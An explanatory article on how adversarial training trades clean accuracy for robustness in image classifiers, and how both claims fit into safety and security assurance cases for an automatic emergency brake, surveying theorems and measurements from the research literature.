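# Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness in combined safety and security arguments

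## Two claims about one trained model

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct outputs on inputs that somebody has deliberately altered to mislead it. Engineers usually obtain it through adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered inputs. This training tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the mistakes are not always the ones it would have made otherwise. Where mistakes can injure people, this side effect links the safety argument, which relies on the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, to the security argument, which relies on its resistance to attack. Separate teams often write these arguments, although both are about the same model.

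*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attack. It gives the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver detect accidental damage. But an adversary can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against deliberate changes.

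A car's automatic emergency brake might use a camera to photograph the road and a classifier (a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories) to label each picture "person ahead" or "no person ahead". The brake acts on the label. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm. The main hazard here is a braking system that has failed to detect a person, and another is a car braking hard for nobody with traffic close behind.

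### Attacks and the two accuracies

An evasion attack alters an input while a model is in use so that the model gives a wrong output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the altered input an adversarial example and distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training. The change to an image can be so slight that a person would still label it correctly. An attacker who knows the model's internals can compute the change directly. One who can only submit inputs and see the outputs can search for a change by trial and error, or compute it on a substitute model and use it against the real one.

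Any test of resistance must limit what the attacker may do. Otherwise, the attacker could replace the whole picture with an empty road, and "no person ahead" would be correct. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change to an input that the attacker is assumed able to make, measured in a stated norm. A norm expresses the size of a change as a single number. In the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any one value in the picture. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps. In the ℓ2 norm, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses budgets of 8/255 and 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2.

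These norms are convenient to compute with, but they poorly describe the changes that occur on a street. A person wearing a coat with a printed pattern changes a small patch of the image by more than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the right set of allowed changes depends on the domain, and the set chosen for the braking example has to be justified.

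Clean accuracy, also called standard or natural accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every change an attacker can make within the budget. Leaving the input alone is one of the allowed changes, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy on the same test set. Testers can't try every change, so they run strong attacks and count the inputs the model still gets right. A better attack can only lower that count, so a reported robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value unless a mathematical proof backs it.

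An ordinary model is trained without adversarial training, and a robust model is the same kind of model trained with it. The four accuracies below for the braking classifier are invented.

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Errors per 1,000 ordinary pictures | Errors per 1,000 attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 98% | 5% | 20 | 950 |
| Robust model | 95% | 65% | 50 | 350 |

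The accuracy drop is the clean accuracy of the ordinary model minus that of the robust model. Here it is 3 percentage points, which means the robust model makes two and a half times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures. However, an attack that defeats the ordinary model 19 times in 20 defeats the robust one only about one time in three. The measured drop varies a good deal with the task and the budget.

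The attack rate, which is the share of inputs met in use that an attacker has altered, determines which model makes fewer mistakes on the road. A developer can also train against a smaller budget to get a model between these two. The balance at which a developer deploys a model is its operating point. Vassilev and colleagues warn that in most cases no mathematically best trade-off exists, and they want evaluators to measure both properties together for any new defence.

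### What adversarial training does

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,L(\theta,x,y)\,\big]$$

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, x for an input such as a picture, and y for its correct label. The loss L grows as the model's answer on x moves away from y. 𝔼 means an average over pairs of inputs and labels from the data distribution 𝒟, the mix of cases the model is meant to handle.

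Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here δ (delta) is a change to the picture, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually every δ whose norm is at most ε. The formula reads from the inside out. For each picture, the maximum is the highest loss that an allowed change can cause with the model's current weights. The average is over all pictures, and the minimum is over the weights, so the goal is to find the weights with the lowest average worst-case loss.

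In practice, training alternates between the two problems. With the weights fixed, the computer starts from a random allowed change to each picture in a small batch. It calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, then moves the value a small step in that direction. If the total change leaves S, the computer moves it back to the nearest allowed point. After several rounds of this search, called projected gradient descent, it adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping their correct labels, and takes the next batch. Adversarial training requires a lot of computation because it repeats the search for every batch.

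If the worst-case loss is small for a given picture, no change in S can fool the model on that picture. This is a stronger claim than surviving a list of known attacks, but it has two limits that matter to an assessor. The search for the worst case is approximate, and Mądry and colleagues accept that it may miss isolated changes that do more damage. The claim also applies only to changes in S, so it doesn't cover the patterned coat or a budget slightly larger than the one used in training.

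The formulas also show why adversarial training could reduce clean accuracy. Since δ = 0 is always in S, the worst-case loss is never below the ordinary loss, so a model with a low worst-case loss must also have a low ordinary loss. But the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss may not minimise the average ordinary loss. Suppose a faint texture in the picture helps to tell people from lamp posts, and an attacker can reverse it within the budget. Adversarial training then penalises a model for using the texture, even though using it would lower the ordinary loss.

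### What an assurance case is

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 (2022), applies to any property of a system, including safety and security. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains despite efforts to integrate them.

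*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. It defines evidence as an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts people can trust, and an argument as the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. For the brake, the evidence might be a test on a large set of road pictures. The argument might be that these pictures resemble what the camera will see, so the error rate in the test is a fair estimate of the error rate on the road.

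Most of the difficulty is in that middle step. It fails under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, if the test pictures have the same gaps as the training data. It can also fail under natural corruption, which is unintended degradation of an input, such as noise, blur or the effects of weather. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard therefore treats an item of evidence as a result together with its scope of applicability, uncertainty and assumptions. For a test of a neural network, the scope has to include the exact weights tested.

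### The safety claim and the security claim

The safety claim for the brake is: "errors on ordinary inputs are rare enough for this hazard." Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives claims of this type a form that an assessor can check:

$$\Pr\big[\,G \text{ holds} \mid A \text{ holds}\,\big] \;\ge\; AC$$

A is the set of assumptions about the setting, such as a clean lens and a person within a certain distance. G is the guarantee, here that the system reports a person who is there. AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the guarantee holds when the assumptions do. The probability weights each situation by how often it occurs in the intended area of use. Nobody knows these frequencies exactly, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

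Clean accuracy is relevant to this claim but does not settle it. The 98% figure combines missed people with false alarms, which belong to different hazards. It also counts single pictures, whereas a braking system receives a stream of them. Burton's pedestrian example requires correct detection within any sequence of N images, because an isolated miss can be harmless but a run of misses is not. A model that errs on a random 2% of pictures has the same clean accuracy as one that errs on the same 2% of people every time, but the second is far more dangerous.

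The security claim is that an attacker within these limits cannot cause this hazard. It covers every change in S, however rare that change would be by accident, and it does not depend on how often anyone attacks. Neither model in the example supports the claim if it is read strictly. With a robust accuracy of 65%, an attacker succeeds on 35% of the test pictures, and an attacker who can choose the place and the moment will choose from that 35%. Either other parts of the car, such as a radar that checks the camera, must stop those errors from leading to a missed person, or the claim must be limited to how often attacks succeed.

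Suppose the two teams work separately. The safety team tests the ordinary model and files a clean accuracy of 98%. The security team tests the same model, finds 5% accuracy under attack, applies adversarial training and files a result of 65%. Both filed figures are correct, but they describe different models, and the car no longer uses the weights that scored 98%. When the safety team repeats its test on the new weights, it gets 95%. If the acceptance criterion sets a minimum clean accuracy above 95% and no higher than 98%, the safety claim is no longer supported. Retraining on ordinary pictures to recover the lost accuracy would produce a third set of weights, and the 65% result would not be evidence of their robustness.

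Retraining thus causes two problems. The old evidence no longer applies, even if performance has not changed, so the model must be tested again. The new result may also be worse than the old one, and more testing cannot fix that. In conventional software, a team can often add a security check in front of a safety function without changing the function. A network's weights cannot be separated this way, because the same weights process ordinary and attacked pictures. Burton accordingly describes safety assurance as the optimisation of potentially conflicting properties of one trained model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes connecting every safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence stays valid, which would at least make both problems visible. For the brake, both claims would then have to cite the same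 version of the weights.

Judging how serious the conflict is for a real product takes several kinds of evidence. Theorems can show whether it is unavoidable under stated assumptions, for example by establishing whether the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on a given data distribution, is also robust. They can't show whether road images meet those assumptions. Benchmark comparisons can measure how much accuracy existing models lose. Class-by-class measurements can show whether the extra errors involve people or something harmless, and tests on corrupted or shifted data can show whether robust training helps or hurts outside the original test set. Closed-loop tests, in which the model's outputs steer a robot or a simulated car and so affect its next inputs, can show whether extra errors lead to collisions. Decision models can identify the operating point with the least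 expected harm, given the attack rate and the harm from each kind of error. The attack rate can only come from observing deployed systems. Engineering practice can supply a procedure for making the choice, above all through co-engineering, in which teams develop and justify safety and security together and settle conflicts between them explicitly.

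## Proofs that robustness must cost accuracy

The example of faint texture that an attacker can reverse shows how adversarial training could reduce clean accuracy. A proof must show that no classifier, or none of a stated kind, can avoid the loss. Every such proof assumes something about the data, the model or the budget, so an assessor who cites one has to check that the assumption holds for the component.

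### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues turn the texture idea into an artificial task with two classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

In the braking example, y = +1 could mean "person ahead". The strong feature x₁ is like a human outline and agrees with the label with probability p, say 95%. The other features are like bits of texture. Each follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean equal to the label times a small number η (eta). If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time.

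Together, the weak features are more reliable than the outline. Their average has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, or 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the average has the wrong sign for about one input in 740. A classifier that uses only the sign of this average has a clean accuracy above 99%. The same is true whenever η is at least 3/√d.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. Each weak feature then has mean −ηy and the same distribution as in the other class, so the averaging classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time. This attack changes each feature by only 0.06, whereas reversing the outline, whose value is +1 or −1, would take a change of more than 1.

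The theorem covers every classifier for this task, not just the averaging one. If the clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against an attacker with a budget of at least 2η,

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Here δ is an error rate, not a change to a picture as in the formula for adversarial training. For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
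|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that looks only at the outline achieves the last row, so the limit can't be improved there.

Let a be the classifier's clean error rate on inputs with a correct outline, and b its clean error rate on inputs with a misleading one. The overall clean error is pa + (1 − p)b. Suppose the attacker alters an input with a correct outline so that its weak features point to the opposite class. The altered input then looks exactly like a clean input from that class with a misleading outline. The classifier labels the altered input correctly only when it would have mislabeled that clean input, which happens at rate b. By the same reasoning, it is right at rate a on altered inputs with a misleading outline. Robust accuracy is therefore at most pb + (1 − p)a. If the clean error is at most δ, this bound is largest when a = 0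 and b = δ/(1 − p), which gives the limit in the theorem.

This argument holds for any classifier and any amount of training data, although Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, describe it as a result about linear classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues do use a linear classifier to show the effect of training on this data. Ordinary training reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, so both accuracies equal p.

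The result depends on two properties of the data. The strong feature must be imperfect, because there is no limit if p = 1. All the remaining information must be in features that the attacker can reverse within the budget, and the theorem does not apply if the budget is below 2η. The objection based on class separation is that real images of different classes lie too far apart for an attacker to make one class look like the other.

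Tsipras and colleagues ran a simple check on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using linear classifiers that separate fives from sevens. They measured how strongly each pixel correlates with the label. A pixel whose correlation is below ε is of little use to a robust linear classifier. The robust classifier ignored such pixels, while the ordinary one used them. They then trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

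An assessor could repeat this analysis for a component with a few dozen measured inputs, using the accuracy of a model trained only on the strong features as an estimate of p. The analysis is much harder for a camera network, which computes its own features from thousands of pixels, because the assessor would have to find out how far an allowed change can move each of those features.

### A limit for simple classifiers

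*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) starts from a task for which an accurate and robust classifier does exist. Each of n features equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. With 100,000 features, about 51,000 agree with the label and 49,000 disagree, so their sum favours the correct class by about 2,000. Random variation in the sum is only a few hundred, so its sign is almost always right. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000.

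For classifiers that pick some of the features and add them up with equal weight, Nakkiran proves that

$$(\text{error under attack}) + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\;\ge\;1$$

A classifier that uses k features is wrong on a clean input whenever all k disagree with the label, so its clean error is at least 0.49ᵏ. It withstands the attack only if the k features favour the label by more than ε on average, which happens with probability at most exp(−(ε − 0.01)²k/2). Using more features lowers both clean error and robust accuracy exponentially. Eliminating k from the two bounds gives the inequality, with γ = (ε − 0.01)²/(2 ln(1/0.49)).

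At a budget of 0.5, γ is about 0.17, so robust accuracy is at most about 46% when clean error is 1%, and about 21% when clean error is 0.01%. The inequality relates the two error rates directly, but at 99% clean accuracy its limit is looser than the 19% that Tsipras and colleagues obtain, although the two results concern different data. It is also narrower, since it covers only equal weights. For linear classifiers with arbitrary weights, Nakkiran proves only that robust accuracy stays below a constant, about 89% at this budget.

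The proof depends on the restriction to simple classifiers. A classifier that rounds every feature to −1 or +1 before adding them undoes the attack completely, so its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy. Nakkiran therefore blames the tradeoff on the structure of current classifiers rather than on the data, and Morris and colleagues pursue the same idea for richer model classes.

To apply the inequality, an assessor has to establish what kind of function the component computes. A filter that counts suspicious words might resemble Nakkiran's classifiers. A deep network does not, so the inequality can't explain a drop in its clean accuracy. The developer can still test the underlying idea by training a larger or differently structured model at the same budget. If the drop shrinks, the old model's structure was part of the cause. If it doesn't, a better model may still exist that training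 failed to find.

### A loss that more data cannot remove

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that collecting more data, as developers often do when accuracy is poor, would not be enough for one family of models. Transformers are the networks behind most language models, and the linear version omits a nonlinear step to make the mathematics manageable. The model receives labelled examples and a new input, which it classifies without changing its weights. It trains on many such tasks, and in adversarial training an attacker alters the new input. In each task, the two classes are normal distributions with opposite means, and the tasks differ only by a rotation.

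Even with unlimited tasks and examples, the adversarially trained model's clean error exceeds the Bayes classifier's by a constant C. The theorem requires enough layers, a suitable loss function such as the logistic loss, and training that finds the best weights. The attacker's ℓ2 budget must be above zero but too small to cancel the difference between the classes. The directions in the data that carry information about the label must also not all have the same variance, because C is zero if they do.

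The reason is easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated. Suppose feature i has mean μᵢ times the label and variance λᵢ. The best weights are then

$$w_i^{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i}\qquad\qquad w_i^{\text{robust}}=\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}$$

where τ (tau) grows with the budget. If all the variances are equal, τ scales every weight by the same factor and no decision changes. Otherwise, the robust model relies less on low-variance features. These can be very informative on clean inputs, but an attacker can override them with a small change.

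As an illustration, take one feature with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and another with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. For an ℓ2 budget of 1, the formulas give these error rates:

| | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.07% | 77% |
| Robust model | 1.2% | 13% |

No classifier can do better than 13% under attack on this data, so the increase in clean error comes with the best robust model and is not a failure of training.

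Kumano also used real images to train standard nonlinear six-layer transformers, which the theorem does not cover. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6% and robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. These figures are averages of five runs. Clean accuracy varied by about 3 to 6 points between runs, so the drop on Caltech-256 could be due to chance.

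Real measurements almost never have exactly equal variances, so the condition that they differ is easy to meet and an assessor learns little from checking it. The size of C is more useful, because the theorem sets no minimum and C may be too small to matter. For a few radar measurements that are roughly normally distributed, an assessor could estimate the means and variances from labelled data and calculate C, as in the illustration. Pixel values in road pictures are not normally distributed, so the same calculation would mean little for the camera.

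### Budgets that cross a class boundary

All of these results assume that an allowed change leaves the correct label the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examine what happens when it does not. For an input x, they define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that would make people assign x to a different class. If a developer trains with a budget larger than ε*(x), a model that is robust at x must keep its label even under a change that moves x into a different class, so it misclassifies the changed input. They call this excessive invariance, because the model ignores a change that alters the correct label.

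A smaller budget avoids that error, but a model trained with it may still fail on changes larger than ε*(x) that leave the meaning intact. Such changes exist for some inputs because the usual norms don't match human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without this mismatch is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Anyone who had such a measure could classify every input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

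They tested the argument on MNIST by altering digits within a budget so that people would read them as different digits. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, an automated method succeeded on 37 of 100 digits. One of the researchers, editing by hand, succeeded on 44 of 50.

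They then tested a model mathematically proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at this budget. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63%. On the hand-made ones, they matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it was based on the original labels, even where the alteration had changed the digit.

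The ordinary model did better on these inputs. Its labels matched people's on 33% of the successful alterations at a budget of 0.3, while a model adversarially trained at that budget matched them on none. The test used few images, but the other robust models also did worse than the ordinary one.

Every model in this comparison had 99% clean accuracy, so that measure did not reveal the problem. MNIST's digits are tidy and centred, and few resemble the altered ones. A robust model can do well on such a dataset by relying on a pattern that has little to do with the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST but would be a poor guide to handwriting in general.

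Tramèr and colleagues point out that the problem must arise in any image dataset with small objects, because a small ℓ2 change is enough to cover one up. This matters for the safety claim because a distant pedestrian may occupy only a few pixels. If the budget is large enough for an attacker to add a pedestrian to an image of an empty road, robust training causes the braking system to keep outputting "no person ahead" when one is there. If the test set contains few distant pedestrians, this error will hardly change clean accuracy.

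An assessor can check for this by showing people inputs that an attacker has altered to the full budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did so for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, at the common budget of 8/255. Their best model had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, with 2,629 altered images fooling it. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled these images, and the team judged that 727 no longer showed a recognisable member of the original class. For 39% of the 727, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Excluding all 727 would raise the model's robust accuracy to 79.49%. With only three human labellers, all from the team, the study can't give a precise rate, but it suggests that even a standard budget crosses some class boundaries.

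Other checks use calculation instead of human judgement. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) compute the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve on a given dataset and attack budget, by finding which examples of different classes an attacker could make indistinguishable. The full calculation takes too much computation in practice, so they also give less demanding ones that yield a range for the lowest error. If the lowest error is above zero, no model can be fully robust on those examples. A value of zero is less informative, since a model will encounter examples on the road that the dataset lacks.

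Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimate the whole data distribution instead. They treat robustness as a blurring of each class over the width of the budget, which makes the classes overlap more and raises the lowest possible error. For CIFAR-10 they calculate that no model can have a proven robust accuracy above 67.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues measured a higher figure, 73.71%, but they counted images that the model classified correctly under a set of attacks, without proof that every other attack within the budget would fail. Zhang and Sun's figure is only as accurate as their estimate of the distribution, and an assessor would face the same difficulty with road pictures.

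### Using a theorem in an assurance case

In an assurance case, a theorem belongs in the argument, where it supports the conditional claim that no classifier can reach both the accuracy and robustness targets if the data and the model meet the theorem's assumptions. With evidence that those assumptions hold, the argument can show that the two requirements cannot both be met before anyone spends money on training.

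Suppose a manufacturer wants the braking classifier to have 98% clean accuracy and 65% robust accuracy. If the road data matched the construction of Tsipras and colleagues with p = 0.95, robust accuracy could not exceed 38%, and the manufacturer would have to change a target or add another sensor. With p = 0.97, the limit would be 64.7%, just below the target. With p = 0.98, the limit would be 98%, so the theorem would not rule out the targets. An error of one percentage point in estimating p could reverse the conclusion, and nobody is likely to know p that precisely for street images.

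A theorem also can't show that the drop in clean accuracy measured in a particular product was unavoidable. The drop may come from the training method, too little data or a model that is too small, so the developer still has to try alternatives such as TRADES, a training loss that lets the developer adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy. These theorems also count all errors equally, so they don't distinguish a missed pedestrian from a false alarm.

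The excessive-invariance argument is the easiest to apply, because it gives developers a test they can run before training. The security team chooses S, the set of changes the attacker may make, and applies the largest of them to road pictures, including some of distant pedestrians. If people no longer agree with the original labels, the team has to redefine S before it trains a model to ignore those changes.

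## Proofs that an accurate and robust classifier can exist

The limit that Tsipras and colleagues derive assumes that an attacker can make an input from one class look exactly like an input from the other. If no change within the budget can do that, their proof doesn't apply. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes lie far enough apart, and they measure the distances between classes in four image datasets.

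### Classes with a gap between them

Yang and colleagues call a data distribution r-separated if inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart:

$$\operatorname{dist}\big(\mathcal{X}^{(i)},\mathcal{X}^{(j)}\big)\;\ge\;2r\qquad\text{for all } i\neq j$$

Here 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all inputs that can occur with label i, and dist is the smallest distance between a member of one set and a member of the other, measured in the same norm as the attacker's budget.

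The classifier in the proof assigns each input to the nearest class. If an attacker moves an input x of class y to a point x′ less than r away, then x′ is less than r from class y. Every member of another class is at least 2r from x, and so more than r from x′, which means the classifier still chooses y. It also classifies the unaltered x correctly, because x is at distance zero from its own class. Clean accuracy is therefore 100%, as is robust accuracy against perturbations smaller than r.

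If the classifier's scores are the distances divided by r, changing the input by r moves each score by at most 1, while on a clean input every wrong class scores at least 2 more than the right one. This suggests that training should aim for a network whose scores change slowly near the data, since it would be robust for the same reason. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues estimated that an ordinary network's outputs could change by about 426 units per unit of change in the input, compared with 26 for an adversarially trained one.

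They measured separation by finding the distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The distances below are in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs of animals in nine broad classes.

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Gap needed (2ε) | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
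|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets have a large enough gap between classes, although SVHN's is only one and a half times the minimum. Yang and colleagues removed a few images before measuring the gaps. They left out three of SVHN's 73,257 images, including a picture that appeared twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. From Restricted ImageNet they left out three duplicated pictures with conflicting labels and two very noisy images. *OCCAM* (2024) reports a similar check of 40,000 Tiny ImageNet training images, which found four duplicates with different labels.

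When two nearly identical images in a benchmark have different labels, the difference is probably a labelling error. But two nearly identical pictures of a foggy road could have different labels that are both correct, because a person was standing there in only one of them. An assessor who removed that pair would remove evidence that the classes overlap.

The theorem concerns every input that can occur, but the measurements cover only collected images, so Yang and colleagues accept that they don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. Closer pairs may exist but be too rare to appear in the test set, and collecting more images can lower the smallest distance but never raise it. In the distribution that Zhang and Sun estimate for CIFAR-10, the classes overlap once an attacker can alter inputs. The two results differ because they make different assumptions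 about uncollected images.

A gap is also weak evidence that anyone could learn the classifier. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distances were 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 from test to training set, still well above 0.062. By the same argument, a perfect robust classifier exists for the randomly labelled images, yet no training method could predict a new image's random label. Much of the gap exists because any two photographs with thousands of pixel values are far apart. The labels matter more on MNIST, where randomising them cut the smallest distance within the training set from 0.737 to 0.231.

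Yang and colleagues also checked that a standard network can represent such a classifier by training one on the test images. On CIFAR-10, it reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack on those images. This rules out the network's structure as the obstacle for those images, but a developer can't train on the images a car will encounter next year.

### How far robust training moves the boundary

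Separated classes leave an empty space for the boundary between them, but Morris and colleagues study two-class data with no such space. They assume that data can occur everywhere, and that the difference between the two class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes classifier's boundary. One class then changes gradually into the other, as pictures of a person might when the light fades. These assumptions exclude r-separated data, so no dataset can satisfy the assumptions of both theorems.

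Let A₀ be the region of inputs that the Bayes classifier labels "person ahead", and let A_ε be the same region for the best robust classifier at budget ε. The robust classifier may have any shape, unlike those in Nakkiran's proof. The theorem, from October 2026, is that within any bounded part of the input space

$$d_H(A_\varepsilon,A_0)\;\le\;\begin{cases}C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners}\\ C_1\,\varepsilon & \text{if the Bayes boundary is smooth}\end{cases}$$

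The Hausdorff distance d_H is the greatest distance from any point in either region to the other region. C₀ and C₁ depend on the data but not on the budget. As the budget shrinks, the robust boundary approaches the Bayes boundary.

The square root arises where the boundary has corners. An attacker can push any input within ε of the boundary across it, so robust training favours a shorter boundary. In two dimensions, cutting back a corner by a distance r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which reduces the error under attack by about εr. It also mislabels an area of about r², where the class densities differ by about r, so the clean error rises by about r³. These two effects balance when r is proportional to √ε. If ε is 0.01, the corner moves by a multiple of 0.1, while a smooth boundary moves by a multiple of 0.01.

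Morris and colleagues call this distance geometric accuracy, which an assessor could mistake for clean accuracy. The theorem doesn't bound the error rate directly. The extra clean error depends on how much data lies between the two boundaries and how much more likely one class is than the other there. If inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, the outer shell of thickness 0.01 holds about 2% of them in two dimensions, 63% in 100 dimensions and practically all of them in 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. The same small displacement of the boundary could therefore affect far more inputs in high dimensions. Many of the changed classifications might add little error, though, because the classes are almost equally likely close to the Bayes boundary.

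The constants also grow with dimension. For a smooth boundary, C₁ is proportional to the number of dimensions if the other properties of the data stay fixed. For CIFAR-10, the number of dimensions times the usual budget is 3,072 × 0.031, or about 95. Because no two images can be more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, the remaining factor in C₁ would have to be about 0.01 or less for the theorem to exclude anything.

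A second version of the theorem covers a finite number of training examples. They must be dense enough to locate the boundary everywhere, so the number required grows exponentially with dimension. For a budget of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the requirements are roughly:

| Dimensions | One example per cell of width 0.1 | Proven sufficient, boundary with corners | Proven sufficient, smooth boundary |
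|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁰ |

Morris and colleagues expect numbers near those in the first column to be enough for a smooth boundary, and attribute the larger requirement to their method of proof. The smooth case needs more examples than the case with corners because its guarantee is tighter. A component with two or three measured inputs could meet these requirements, but a camera could not, given that CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images for its 3,072 dimensions. The finite version also assumes that both classes can occur everywhere in the input space, whereas most arrangements of pixels look like nothing a camera would record, so the table does not predict how many road pictures a developer needs.

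### Why training may not find the classifier

The networks that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 performed far better on training images than on test images. With adversarial training, clean accuracy was 99.8% on the training images and 83.5% on the test images, compared with 93.8% on the test images for an ordinary network. Robust accuracy fell from about 93% in training to 43.5% in testing. The model had enough capacity to fit the altered training images, but what it learned did not carry over to new ones.

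In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) explain how this can happen even when a perfect solution exists and every altered input keeps its correct label. They analyse linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 2) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the correct value 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and ordinary training chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares, (0, 0, 2).

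Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 2). The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second, which was exactly right, is wrong. If the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, with both averaging zero and uncorrelated, the mean squared error on ordinary inputs changes as follows:

$$\underbrace{1^2\times 1+0^2\times 10}_{\text{before}}=1\qquad\qquad\underbrace{0.5^2\times 1+0.5^2\times 10}_{\text{after}}=2.75$$

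Adding a correct example nearly tripled the clean error, because fitting it introduced an error in a direction along which ordinary inputs vary a lot. The harm disappears if there are enough examples to determine every weight.

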